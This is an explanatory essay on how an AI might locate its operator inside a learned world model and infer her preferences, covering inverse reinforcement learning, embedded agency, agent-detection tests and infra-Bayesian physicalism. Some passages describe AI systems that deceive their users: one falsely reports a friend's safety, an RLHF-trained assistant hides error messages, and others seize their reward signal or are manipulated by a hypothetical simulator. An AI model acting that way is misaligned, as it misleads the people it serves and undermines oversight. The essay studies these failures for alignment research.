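# Modelling a human operator as part of the world in order to learn their preferences

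## The problem and the concepts it uses

Value learning is the problem of building an AI system that infers from evidence what people want, instead of receiving a complete list of goals from its programmers. A capable system will need a model of the people around it anyway, at least to predict what they will do. In one approach, the system could use that model to infer the preferences of its operator, the person it serves.

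*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned the approach into a design. A system builds a model of its environment from sensor data and has some way to rate possible outcomes. Its programmers mark one part of the model as the operator. They write an explicit rule for deriving the operator's preferences over outcomes from that part, and add a mechanism that adjusts the system's ratings to match those preferences. The system then does whatever leads to the best-rated outcome. Soares calls this a "do what I mean" architecture.

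Give the operator a name, Ana, and the design fits on one line. Write M for the system's model of the world, Ana(M) for the part of M that the programmers marked, and E for the extraction rule. The preferences are U = E(Ana(M)), and the system picks the action a for which the sum

Σ P(x | a) · U(x)

is largest, where x runs over the possible outcomes and P(x | a) is the probability that M gives to x if the system does a. M has two jobs here. It predicts what actions lead to, and it is also the place where the system looks up what Ana wants. A change that improves M for the first job can wreck it for the second, and much of the difficulty comes from that.

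Soares argues that even a system intelligent enough to understand what Ana wants would need the rule, because understanding an intention is separate from acting on it. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they still use contraceptives. Similarly, M could contain knowledge of Ana's wishes, as it does of the tides, but her wishes would not affect the ratings unless the programmers used E to connect the two.

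### Learning a reward function from behaviour

A *world model*, such as M, is a system's internal description of how the world works, which it uses to predict the effects of its actions. A *utility function*, such as U above, assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that someone prefers. Researchers who study sequences of decisions usually score single steps instead, using a *reward function* r(s, a) that gives the reward for taking action a in state s. The value of a whole course of events is then r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …, where the discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

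An obvious candidate for the extraction rule is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and searches by trial and error for behaviour that scores well. IRL instead takes a record of the states a person was in and the actions she took, and infers a reward function from it. To do this, it assumes that she acted to maximise her expected total reward, or came close to doing so.

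Without the assumption, the record is compatible with any preferences, since Ana might have acted at random or against her own interests. Even with the assumption, more than one reward function fits the record. For example, a reward function that assigns zero reward to everything makes every course of action optimal, so it fits any record. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and handled it with heuristics, such as preferring, among the reward functions that fit, one that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin.

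IRL can work at very large scale when the situation suits it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of Google Maps trips as the largest published application they know of. The engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But the road network supplied the states, the turns supplied the actions, and the engineers already knew that each trip recorded a driver's choices. When the operator is modelled as part of the world, the learner has to identify the person, their states and their actions itself, and that is the part of the problem that matters most here.

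### The friend in hiding

Soares counts IRL as one version of his design, but gives an example that existing forms of IRL do not handle. Ana has a friend who must go into hiding. The system can either take the friend to safety, or abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and use the resources it saves to improve Ana's life. Either way, it reports that the friend is safe, and Ana trusts the report.

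If the system goes by what Ana observes, it will choose the second plan. Suppose the friend's safety is worth 100 to Ana, the extra comfort is worth 5, and she is 99 per cent sure of the report. She would then value the honest plan at 0.99 × 100 = 99 and the second at 99 + 5 = 104, when they are actually worth 100 and 5. Ana cares about her friend, and the report is only her evidence about the friend. Most people in her place would reject the second plan if they knew the state of the world directly.

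*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's research agenda at the time, calls IRL a good start and describes it as assuming a reward function over observations. The textbook version attaches rewards to states, but it also assumes that the person sees the state. The two descriptions are equivalent for someone who sees the whole state, but Ana sees only part of it.

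The people who rate the outputs of today's AI assistants do not see everything relevant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has people compare pairs of outputs and trains the system to produce what they favour. Earlier theory of the method assumed that the raters see everything relevant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its rater sees only observations, forms a belief about what happened, and favours whichever run has the higher expected value under that belief, with some noise. Standard training on such ratings rewards whatever looks best to the rater. Lang and colleagues prove that, when the state determines what the rater sees, any resulting behaviour that falls short of the truly best behaviour has at least one of two faults. It leads the rater to overestimate how well things went (deceptive inflation), or it gives up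 real value to make a good impression (overjustification). In their toy example, an assistant installs software and learns to hide the error messages from the user.

Modelling the rater's beliefs helps, but only partly. If the learner knows exactly how the rater forms beliefs from observations, the ratings sometimes determine the value of every course of events up to a constant. Lang and colleagues show that in other realistic cases an ambiguity remains however many ratings the learner collects, and that it can be large enough to allow arbitrarily bad choices. The learner also needs a source for its model of the rater's beliefs. A usable model of Ana therefore has to include both what she wants and what she thinks is happening, and her behaviour shows only the combined effect of the two.

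### An operator inside the world

An *ontology* is the set of things and states a model uses to describe the world. A chess program's ontology contains pieces and squares, and a chemist's contains molecules. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has a convenient ontology in which a person takes in states and produces actions, and a reward function connects the two.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to show what this picture leaves out. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. They call an agent in her position *embedded* and list four characteristics: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than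 its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of parts similar to those of everything else.

"Embedded Agency" applies this contrast mainly to the AI system, but in value learning it applies just as much to the person. IRL models Ana as if she were like Alexei, who acts on his world from outside through a controller, but she is like Emmy, who is part of hers. Ana has no controller to mark where her choices enter the world. A signature, a sigh and a muscle twitch are all physical events, and only some of them express a preference. She is also smaller than the world, so her beliefs about it are incomplete and sometimes wrong, as they were about her friend. And because she is made of ordinary matter, the system's actions can change her, including her preferences.

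The theory of embedded agents is still being developed. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe the separation of agent and environment as the standard assumption of reinforcement learning, and they need a long mathematical construction to drop it. Their agents hold beliefs about whole "universes" that contain the agent itself, and they predict their own actions as well as what they will perceive. The paper is about how agents predict one another and cooperate, which is a different problem from learning a person's preferences.

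### Two requirements

Soares and Fallenstein reduce the task to two requirements. The operator model must let someone extract the operator's preferences from it, and it must be able to become arbitrarily accurate, to the point where it represents the operator as a subsystem embedded in the larger world.

Each requirement is easy to meet on its own. If the model of Ana consists of a reward function that she maximises, E just returns that function. A perfect physical simulation of Ana meets the accuracy requirement, but none of its variables is labelled "preference". Extraction is easy in the crude model because that model falsely represents Ana as containing a fixed table of rewards. A more accurate model would drop that falsehood, and E could then no longer just return the reward function.

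According to Soares, the marking of the operator has to survive as the system goes from modelling her as a simple reward function to modelling her as a fuzzy, changing part of reality, made of cells, which are made of atoms, which arise from quantum fields. A different problem arises at each step, so the steps are worth examining separately.

At the start, M describes Ana by a reward function r and the claim that she maximises it. E returns r. The only problem is that M fails to predict some of her behaviour, such as paying for a gym membership and then staying at home.

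The system learns a more realistic model of Ana, with habits, moods, lapses of memory and opinions that shift over the years. Its predictions improve, but no single r describes her any longer. M now predicts that Ana would choose differently when tired than when rested, and that next year she will disagree with both choices. E therefore has either no r to return or several. Someone has to decide which of these dispositions count as preferences and which as mistakes.

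A model of Ana at the level of cells includes neurons, hormones and muscle fibres, but doesn't explicitly represent her choices. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from actions, and this model labels neither. Before anyone can apply IRL, they have to specify which events in her body are actions and which are other processes, such as digestion. The operator's boundary is also hard to define, because cells die and divide, so a marking on a fixed set of them goes out of date.

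If the programmers mark the atoms that compose Ana today, some years later much of the marked matter will be in the air, the soil and other people, because she eats, breathes and sheds skin. Ana herself will be largely unmarked. A marking that stays on her has to follow a pattern of atoms, and the programmers have to specify that pattern loosely enough to include Ana after an illness and tightly enough to exclude a lifelike robot of her.

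In quantum field theory, even atoms are no longer basic. Particles are excitations of fields that extend through all of space, and two electrons have no separate identities, so we can't label one and leave out the other. M might by now predict Ana better than it ever has, but Ana(M) and E, as the programmers first wrote them, no longer refer to anything in it.

A sensible engineer would not have a system plan Ana's dinner in terms of quantum fields. Soares notes that people rarely think about the things around them at the level of atoms, and that higher levels of description seem to be the relevant ones for stating goals. He therefore recommends research on world models that keep several levels at once. Such models would help, but they would not settle the matter, because the system will revise the higher levels too, as the step from the reward function to the fuzzy person shows, and something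 must still determine which level E reads when two levels describe Ana differently.

### Why not train on labels or ratings

The obvious alternative is to show the system many outcomes that people have labelled good or bad and let it generalise. This is much simpler because the system needs no theory of Ana, but the examples may not cover every case that matters. If the data contain many happy people with high ratings and many suffering people with low ones, Soares argues, the simplest generalisation may be that human-shaped things which proclaim happiness are valuable. A system that acts on this might build animatronic figures. Adding an animatronic figure with a low rating to the data would fix this, but only if a programmer thinks of it, and Soares suspects that many such examples are so obvious that nobody would think to include them.

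The system could ask about the gaps in its data, but it would still have to know which gaps matter. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. A system with a refined model of humans may already have the information it needs to ask about brains first. The labels look complete to the programmer, but the model of Ana would show the gaps, because her views on cases that nobody thought to label are facts about her.

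Soares discusses reward signals only in a footnote. He argues that a system that maximises a signal from its users behaves as they intend only until it can gain decisive control of the signal. Ratings also have the same problem as the hidden friend, since people can rate only what they see.

Modelling the operator adds complexity, because the system must not only classify outcomes but also model people and extract their preferences about outcomes as those people conceive of them. Soares judged this capability "critical in the long run, but hard to make immediate research progress upon". He suggested two places to start. The first was further work on IRL and on other ways of constructing a satisfactory first model of the operator. The second was a doubly indirect scheme, in which a system learns from labelled data how to extract preferences. He warned that this scheme could require the system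 to be highly open to correction and highly cautious under uncertainty.

Eleven years later, the first requirement looks more tractable than the second. Engineers can fit preferences to behaviour on a very large scale once they have separated the person from her surroundings, as the Google Maps work did, but nobody has a complete method that works without that separation.

Anyone building Soares's design has to find Ana in the world model, choose a model of how she decides, and resolve what her behaviour doesn't determine about her preferences. They then have to either translate those preferences when the world model changes or use the modelled Ana's judgement in place of a utility function. They also have to keep the system from changing her into someone easier to satisfy. Finally, they have to test whether the result is right.

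## Finding the operator inside a model of the world

In Soares's design, the programmers first label one part of the world model M as Ana. This is easy if people wrote M by hand, because M will have variables with names such as "Ana's position" and "Ana's last message", and the programmers can list them. But a capable system learns M from data, so the variables have no names.

### Why a label made by hand does not last

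Suppose the system trains a neural network with 1,000 internal variables to predict its sensor data. The programmers find that variables 400 to 420 track Ana, so they write the extraction rule E to read those 21 variables. A month later the system learns M afresh, with more data and a different random start. Training improves the network's predictions, but it doesn't fix the order of the variables, because shuffling them along with their connections leaves the predictions unchanged. Variables 400 to 420 may now track the weather. E still runs and returns a utility function, but the function has nothing to do with Ana. M's predictions are at least as good as before, so no error message alerts the programmers.

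Updating the old network instead of starting again would keep the variables' numbering more stable, but their meanings can still change. An early model might use a single variable for "someone is at home", and a better one might replace it with separate variables for whether Ana, her flatmate and the cat are at home.

The programmers could label Ana again after every change, but they would have to understand each new M well enough to find her in it, and a system that learns all the time would keep changing M while they looked. They need a description of Ana that they can apply to any M, including ones they have never examined. Researchers have mostly worked on a broader task, a test that would find agents (things that pursue goals) wherever they occur, including Ana.

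### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes two ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can work from its physical make-up, or we can treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he calls the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this distinction into a calculation by comparing two kinds of explanation for a record of a system's inputs and outputs. A device explanation is a rule that predicts the next output directly from the history of inputs and outputs. An agent explanation is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for that goal and errs at some rate ε.

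There are many possible rules and many possible goals, so Orseau and colleagues average over each kind, with a weight for every candidate. Write p_device and p_agent for the probabilities that the two averages give to the record. If both kinds of explanation are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = p_agent / (p_agent + p_device).

A falling stone is classed as a device because Newton's laws directly predict its parabolic path. "It wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the path is a parabola. The policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is the opposite case. "It wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot, whereas a mechanical description of the network is a huge list of weights.

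The experiment applied the method to an object that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanations were four goals, one per balloon. The device explanations were rules that choose the next move from the last move and the kind of cell in front. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. The figures below are the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of explanation assigns to the path. A lower figure means a better explanation, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

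| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turning whenever there is a wall in front | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then off to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
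| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The difference of 6.85 for the magenta balloon amounts to odds of about 940 to 1. The clumsy route to the blue balloon also counts as goal-seeking, which is encouraging for a test that has to recognise people. To handle the change of balloon, Orseau and colleagues let the agent explanation switch goals occasionally. Without that allowance, the agent figure was 92.14 and the device explanation won. Ana changes her mind several times a day, so a test without it could class her as a device.

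The result also depends on how the explanations are weighted. If the device explanations include every possible program, they include one that plans for goals, so describing any agent as a device adds at most a fixed length to the description. But if the weights also penalise slow programs, the time spent planning counts against the devices and not against the agent explanations, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising goals to compensate. They accept that the result is relative to the observer, and call it a subjective probability.

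For finding Ana, though, the bigger limitation is the starting assumption that someone has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs. The test can classify a region of M only after someone has proposed that region.

### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises a different objection to this method, which is that it is based only on what a system actually does. The paper defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock of exactly the right size can block a pipe as well as a plumber can, but under this definition it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm does count as one, because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

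The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands on the chosen side with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the cheese is moved so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, and the mouse learns this, the two probabilities swap and a mouse that wants cheese starts going left.

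To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a mechanism, which sets how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule, the mechanism for its position is the probability of slipping, and the mechanism for the cheese is the probability that it is on the right. An experimenter then holds all but two variables fixed, changes one of them, and draws an arrow from it to the other if the other changes. Both the slip probability and the location of the cheese affect the mouse's decision rule.

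Further experiments distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means to the cheese. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, the mouse also stops responding to the cheese's location, so it was responding because its choice had consequences. The procedure labels the choice a decision and the cheese a utility. It then groups decisions and utilities that these arrows connect, and calls each group an agent.

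Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the right description under five assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change, which Ana doesn't do. Weaker conditions are enough to find her decisions, but then the procedure may also label other things as decisions. It is also slow. With 40 two-valued variables, confirming that one has no direct effect on another can require checking up to 2³⁸ settings of the rest, or about 275 billion. Faster procedures exist, but they require further assumptions.

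Nobody can rearrange Ana's city to see what she does, but the system could run the experiments inside a learned world model, M. Kenton and colleagues expect their method to suit software simulations, where experiments are easy to run. The answers would only be as good as M's predictions about situations that never happened. The requirement that Ana should know about the change is also somewhat circular, because to inform the modelled Ana, the system must know which variables carry information to her, and that is part of what it is trying to find out. It could get around this by letting the altered world run long enough for anything able to learn from experience to notice the change.

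Kenton and colleagues worked through cases on paper but did not run the procedure on a real system. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) nevertheless adopts their definition under the name "functional agency", and notes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people do when discussing humans. Looser conditions are fine for monitoring AI systems, but they leave more candidates to rule out when the aim is to find one particular operator.

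### Scoring how well a goal predicts a decision

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) criticise the causal procedure because its result depends on which variables the modeller has labelled as mechanisms, so two equivalent descriptions of the same mouse can give different answers. They also object that it gives only a yes or a no. They replace it with a score that measures how goal-directed a decision is towards a utility function by how much the function helps to predict the decision.

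The calculation starts from a guess about which variable is the decision and what the utility function u might be. People pursue goals with varying skill, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that is possible, and for each level they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. For a single choice this gives the Boltzmann rule, which makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(β·u). At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the best option becomes certain. They pick the β that predicts the observed behaviour best and subtract the accuracy of pure guessing. For a choice among n options, the score is

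max over β of E[ ln P_β(choice) − ln(1/n) ],

where E is the average over the person's actual choices. With several decisions, the terms add up.

Ana can walk to work by a left route or a right one. Let u be 1 if she arrives early and 0 if she doesn't, and suppose only the left route gets her there early. She takes it 90 per cent of the time. The best β makes the predicted probability of "left" equal to 0.9, which happens at β = ln 9, about 2.2. Her score is then

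0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats,

a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. If she tossed a coin, she would score 0. If she always went left, she would score ln 2, about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. In the paper's own example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19.

Doubling u or reversing its sign doesn't change the score, because the best β halves or changes sign to compensate. Someone who reliably avoids arriving early would therefore score as high as someone who reliably tries to arrive early. A high score for Ana means that arrival time is probably relevant to her choice, but we can't infer from it which arrival times she prefers.

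A ball that rolls into the left-hand gutter nine times in ten also scores 0.37 for a utility function that favours that gutter. The score uses only the probabilities of what happens, which are the same for the ball and Ana. Roadworks on the left route would reveal the difference, since Ana would switch routes and the ball would keep rolling left. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score may not hold when circumstances change, and leave combining it with interventions to future work.

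Two small experiments used CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which the player must get from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while a wind blows it upwards an extra square with probability 0.3. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. In the first experiment, the player acted at random between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. The score fell towards 0 as the player acted at random more often, both for the true reward function and for the best-fitting utility function found by a search with a small neural network.

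The second experiment widened the goal from one square to four and used a player that was always optimal. The score for the true reward function fell, because doing well at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting function stayed high, because the player headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those. This is a small instance of the ambiguity in reading preferences from behaviour. If Ana would be happy with any of four cafés and always goes to the nearest, this method will tend to infer that she wants only that one.

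Computing the score requires running different behaviours in the environment and measuring the results, so a recording of Ana's life isn't enough. M could serve as that environment. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the computation may be intractable for large problems, and that two nearly identical behaviours can get very different scores if an early difference leads to different parts of the world.

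### Searching every region

All of these methods need someone to supply the variables. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, starts from a world in which nobody has. He was trying to state preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, for a purely physical universe, and for this he had to say which physical objects have preferences. His universe is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that each hold one of a few values and change in discrete steps by a fixed rule. A structure is any finite set of cells together with their current values. For a structure s that exists at time i, the probability that its utility function is u comes from Bayes' rule:

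P(u | s at i) = P(s at i | u) · P(u) / P(s at i).

P(u) is how plausible the goal u is before looking at s, and Oesterheld suggests making it higher for goals with shorter descriptions. P(s at i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted u would put s in that place at that time. He therefore equates a structure's goal with the goal someone might have had in choosing it.

Suppose 1,000 different structures would fit in a given space. Someone who wants a steady temperature picks a thermostat with probability 0.1, because few of the other structures would keep the temperature steady. Someone who wants entropy to increase picks the thermostat with probability 0.001, because entropy increases whichever structure they pick. If the two goals are equally plausible before the thermostat is observed, "steady temperature" is 100 times as probable as "increasing entropy" afterward.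 The formula therefore fits the idea that a thing's goals are the results it produces that most other things would not.

Oesterheld includes every structure as a candidate agent, so he does not have to decide in advance what the agents are. He relies on the meaningless structures getting a constant utility function, which makes them irrelevant. This produces a huge number of candidates. A grid of only 10 by 10 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ sets of cells, about 10³⁰. The sum over possible utility functions makes the formula impossible to compute even in theory, and there are no experiments. Oesterheld also worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the total, and notes that the formula is hard to check because nobody can compute it.

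### What a learned model adds

None of these four works includes a test on a learned world model with a person in it. If M is a neural network, its internal variables may not correspond neatly to things like a decision or a route to work. It might be possible to look inside the network for agents directly. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues thought this could eventually reveal which variables a system's goals concern, but that the research was at a very early stage.

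*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses classifiers that Xu and Rivera trained on the internal activations of networks. Some of the networks had learned from sparse feedback and others from dense feedback, and Xu and Rivera assumed that sparse feedback is what produces goal-directedness. Such a classifier relies on examples instead of a definition, so there has to be some reason to believe that it will generalise from them. It also estimates whether the network itself pursues goals, whereas the problem with Ana is to find a person whom the network represents. M could represent her even if it were a completely passive predictor.

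Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their arguments is that the same behaviour fits goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any cheese, cheese right now, or just to stop being hungry, and a player who wins a tennis match might have wanted just to win or to win by a margin. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

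One of their less damaging examples is a maze with no cheese in it, where wandering about is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. MacDermott and colleagues' score is 0 for every mouse in that maze, which seems right for a goal that nothing there can advance. The argument about fineness is harder to answer, but it weakens E more than it weakens the search for Ana, since we can locate a mouse without knowing whether it prefers cheddar. The builder of a value-learning system can also do without an objective measure of agency, provided there is some defensible way to choose the variables. That choice greatly affects where the boundary between the person and the rest of the world falls.

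### Where the person ends

Ana decides to press the left of two buttons, but her hand trembles, so one time in ten she hits the right-hand one. If the model's decision variable is the button she hits, she chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time and scores 0.37 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. If the decision variable is the intention in her brain, she is always correct and scores 0.69. Moving the boundary between Ana and her environment from her finger to her brain nearly doubles the score, although nothing about Ana has changed. The tremor is a flaw in her decisions under the first model, but under the second it is part of the environment, like the ice under the mouse.

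Drawing the boundary wherever the score is highest would favour boundaries that enclose something predictable, and we would learn nothing about Ana. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic behaviour gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, since some utility function always favours doing exactly that. They also prove that if a decision affects a result only through some intermediate thing, the decision scores at least as high for the intermediate thing as for the result. This makes it hard to identify what Ana wants outside the boundary. If she texts her friend a warning that can reach the friend only through the words on the phone, she scores at least as high for wanting those words on a screen as for wanting her friend to know about the danger.

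The causal test can mistake the phone for the decision-maker. Kenton and colleagues explain that if a model leaves out a real decision but includes what the decision directly affects, their procedure labels the effects as decisions. A model that has a variable for the text message but none for Ana's choice to send it will therefore put the decision in the phone. The number of agents also depends on how detailed the model is. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common design for learning systems in which one component, the critic, estimates how good each action would be and another, the actor, acts on those estimates. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, while a coarser one contains only one. Since a brain also has parts that evaluate and parts that act, a detailed model could presumably divide a person into more than one agent in the same way.

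Oesterheld's formula avoids choosing a boundary by accepting all of them. Ana is a structure, and so are Ana without her left hand, Ana with her phone, and Ana with her phone and the table it is lying on. These structures will have similar utility functions, and nothing in the formula identifies one of them as the real Ana. Orseau and colleagues could run their comparison on each of these candidates, but the paths in their grid came from an object whose boundary was already clear.

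For prediction, the boundary between Ana and the rest of the world can often be drawn wherever is convenient, but E's answer can depend on where it is drawn. Suppose Ana keeps her appointments in a notebook and follows it without thinking. Someone changes "dentist" to "casino", and she goes to the casino. If the notebook is outside her, she has a false belief about her plans and E should discount the trip. If the notebook is part of her memory, then part of her has changed, and E might report that she now wants to gamble. The same question arises about whose words they are when her phone completes a sentence and she sends it without reading it. A good boundary for E puts such things where Ana herself would put them, but none of the four tests uses any information about where she would.

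### Thermostats and firms

Dennett calls the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. For Orseau and colleagues it is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". Kenton and colleagues' answer depends on whether they include the process that created the thermostat. An installed thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The same goes for most AI systems that learn by trial and error, where the training process adapts and the finished policy does not. A thermostat scores well in Oesterheld's formula because it does what someone who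 wanted a steady temperature would choose.

A thermostat could easily get a higher predictive score than Ana. The score adds up over decisions, so a device that switches a heater correctly once a minute could score up to 1,440 × 0.69, or almost 1,000 nats a day. Ana's walk to work adds 0.37 nats to her score. Dividing by the number of decisions would help, but the thermostat would still score 0.69 per decision, and Ana would score less because people are less predictable.

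A list of agents that includes some thermostats is still useful if Ana is on it and there is a way to pick her out. Stricter tests could be worse, because much of what Ana does is habitual. On an ordinary morning she may respond to her surroundings about as flexibly as a thermostat, and a test that excluded everything that simple might exclude her during that time.

Firms are harder to handle because they are made of people. Ana's employer adapts its prices to the market, and Ana makes some of the pricing decisions. Any region of M that contains the firm therefore includes Ana at work, so it overlaps with any region that contains her. If E reads the firm by mistake, it will return a sensible and coherent preference, such as an interest in profit, which will also predict much of Ana's behaviour at work.

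### Picking out one agent among many

Even a perfect test for agents would pick out Ana's neighbours, her employer, her cat and the AI system itself as well as Ana, without showing which of them is the operator. The programmers have to add a condition that only Ana meets. The system's observations are a promising basis for that condition because they do not change when the system relearns M. *Values*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, notes that all world models must ultimately be grounded in observations. The programmers could define the operator as the agent whose decisions explain the keystrokes on a certain console on the day of installation. Each new version of M has to account for those same keystrokes, so the definition can still work even if relearning changes every internal variable.

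But Ana's finger, Ana herself, and the manager who told her what to type can all explain the same keystroke. The boundary problem returns as a causal chain with several agents along it. The definition also identifies the operator only on the first day. After that, the system has to track her through M and notice if a colleague takes her place at the keyboard.

People also affect one another. Rajcic and Søgaard put a second mouse in the maze, so that each mouse's decision depends on what the other will do. This dependence is circular, and the work required by the methods they review for solving such cases grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Kenton and colleagues allow circular dependence among the decision rules, so their procedure can represent two mice that adapt to each other, but it has difficulty when both mice want the same thing.

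Kenton and colleagues discovered this with an assistance game, in which a robot helps a human, the two share one utility function, and only the human knows what it is. Their procedure found a single agent that made both the human's and the robot's decisions, because its grouping step joins any decisions that serve the same utility. If Ana and her friend's mother both want the friend to be safe, for its own sake, the procedure would join them as well. A value-learning system is supposed to learn ratings that match Ana's, so the better it learns them, the less the procedure can distinguish it from her. A system that mistook its own decisions for the operator's would find plenty of evidence that she approved of them. They hope to fix the grouping step, perhaps by using what each agent can remember of earlier decisions.

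There may also be more than one Ana. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an environment much larger than an agent can contain copies of it, and that what the agent controls then depends on where we draw the boundary around it. The AI system is part of the world, so an accurate M describes the system's own computers, which hold a detailed model of Ana. This model of Ana makes the choices she would make and responds to changes as she would, so it could pass any of the four tests that she passes. A test for goal-seeking behaviour can't be used to tell the woman from the computation about her. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure of agency for programs instead of regions, which makes the operator a program that the universe runs.

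## Finding the operator as a program that the universe runs

In Kosoy's proposal, the same mathematics is supposed to find Ana in the world model and return her utility function, two tasks that the methods above keep separate, even if the model describes only quantum fields. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022) introduces Kosoy as a research associate at MIRI.

Kosoy and Appel wrote *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) to describe an agent that has no special place in the world it reasons about. In 2022 Kosoy used the theory to design PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance"), a protocol for learning an operator's values.

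### The trouble with bridge rules

The standard mathematical model of an ideal agent places the agent outside its world, like Alexei at his video game. If such an agent learns the laws of physics, it still needs what Kosoy and Appel call bridge rules. These translate the physical state of the world into the pixels its camera records, and its motor commands back into physics. A rule for extracting Ana's choices from a physical model would need similar bridge rules for her.

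Kosoy and Appel suspect that bridge rules take more bits to write down than the laws of physics do. This matters because learners of this kind prefer simple hypotheses, and that preference works badly when simplicity depends on the agent's viewpoint. For example, if someone throws a towel over the camera, every pixel goes black. "All pixels are black" is a very short description, so the agent would take seriously a hypothesis in which physics changes at that moment, since it is only slightly more complex than one in which physics stays the same.

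Such an agent can also be fooled about where it is. Kosoy and Appel imagine an AI called Kappa in our universe and a superintelligence called Mu in a hypothetical one. Mu runs simulations of Kappa's surroundings in which the bridge rules are much shorter than in the real world. Kappa prefers simple hypotheses, so it becomes almost certain that it is in a simulation. Mu can then make the simulation depart from reality at a chosen moment, so that Kappa takes an irreversible action that suits Mu. This can happen even if Mu doesn't exist, because Kappa only has to consider the hypothesis. An AI learning Ana's values could therefore end up serving an imaginary simulator instead of her.

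### Which programs is the universe running?

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis covers both the state of the physical world and the output of every program. Different hypotheses can describe the physical state in different terms. Program outputs are included because a reasoner with limited computing power can have beliefs about them without knowing what most of them are. A complete assignment of outputs to programs is called a "computational universe". It doesn't have to be mathematically correct, so the AI can consider what would follow if a program for adding 2 and 2 returned 5. Formally, a hypothesis Θ is a joint belief about Γ × Φ, where Γ is the set of computational universes and Φ is the set of physical states.

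The *bridge transform* takes such a hypothesis and determines which programs the physical world runs. Suppose there are only two programs, P and Q, and each outputs 0 or 1. This gives four computational universes, written 00, 01, 10 and 11, with P's output first. The physical world is a single lamp, which is lit exactly when P outputs 1.

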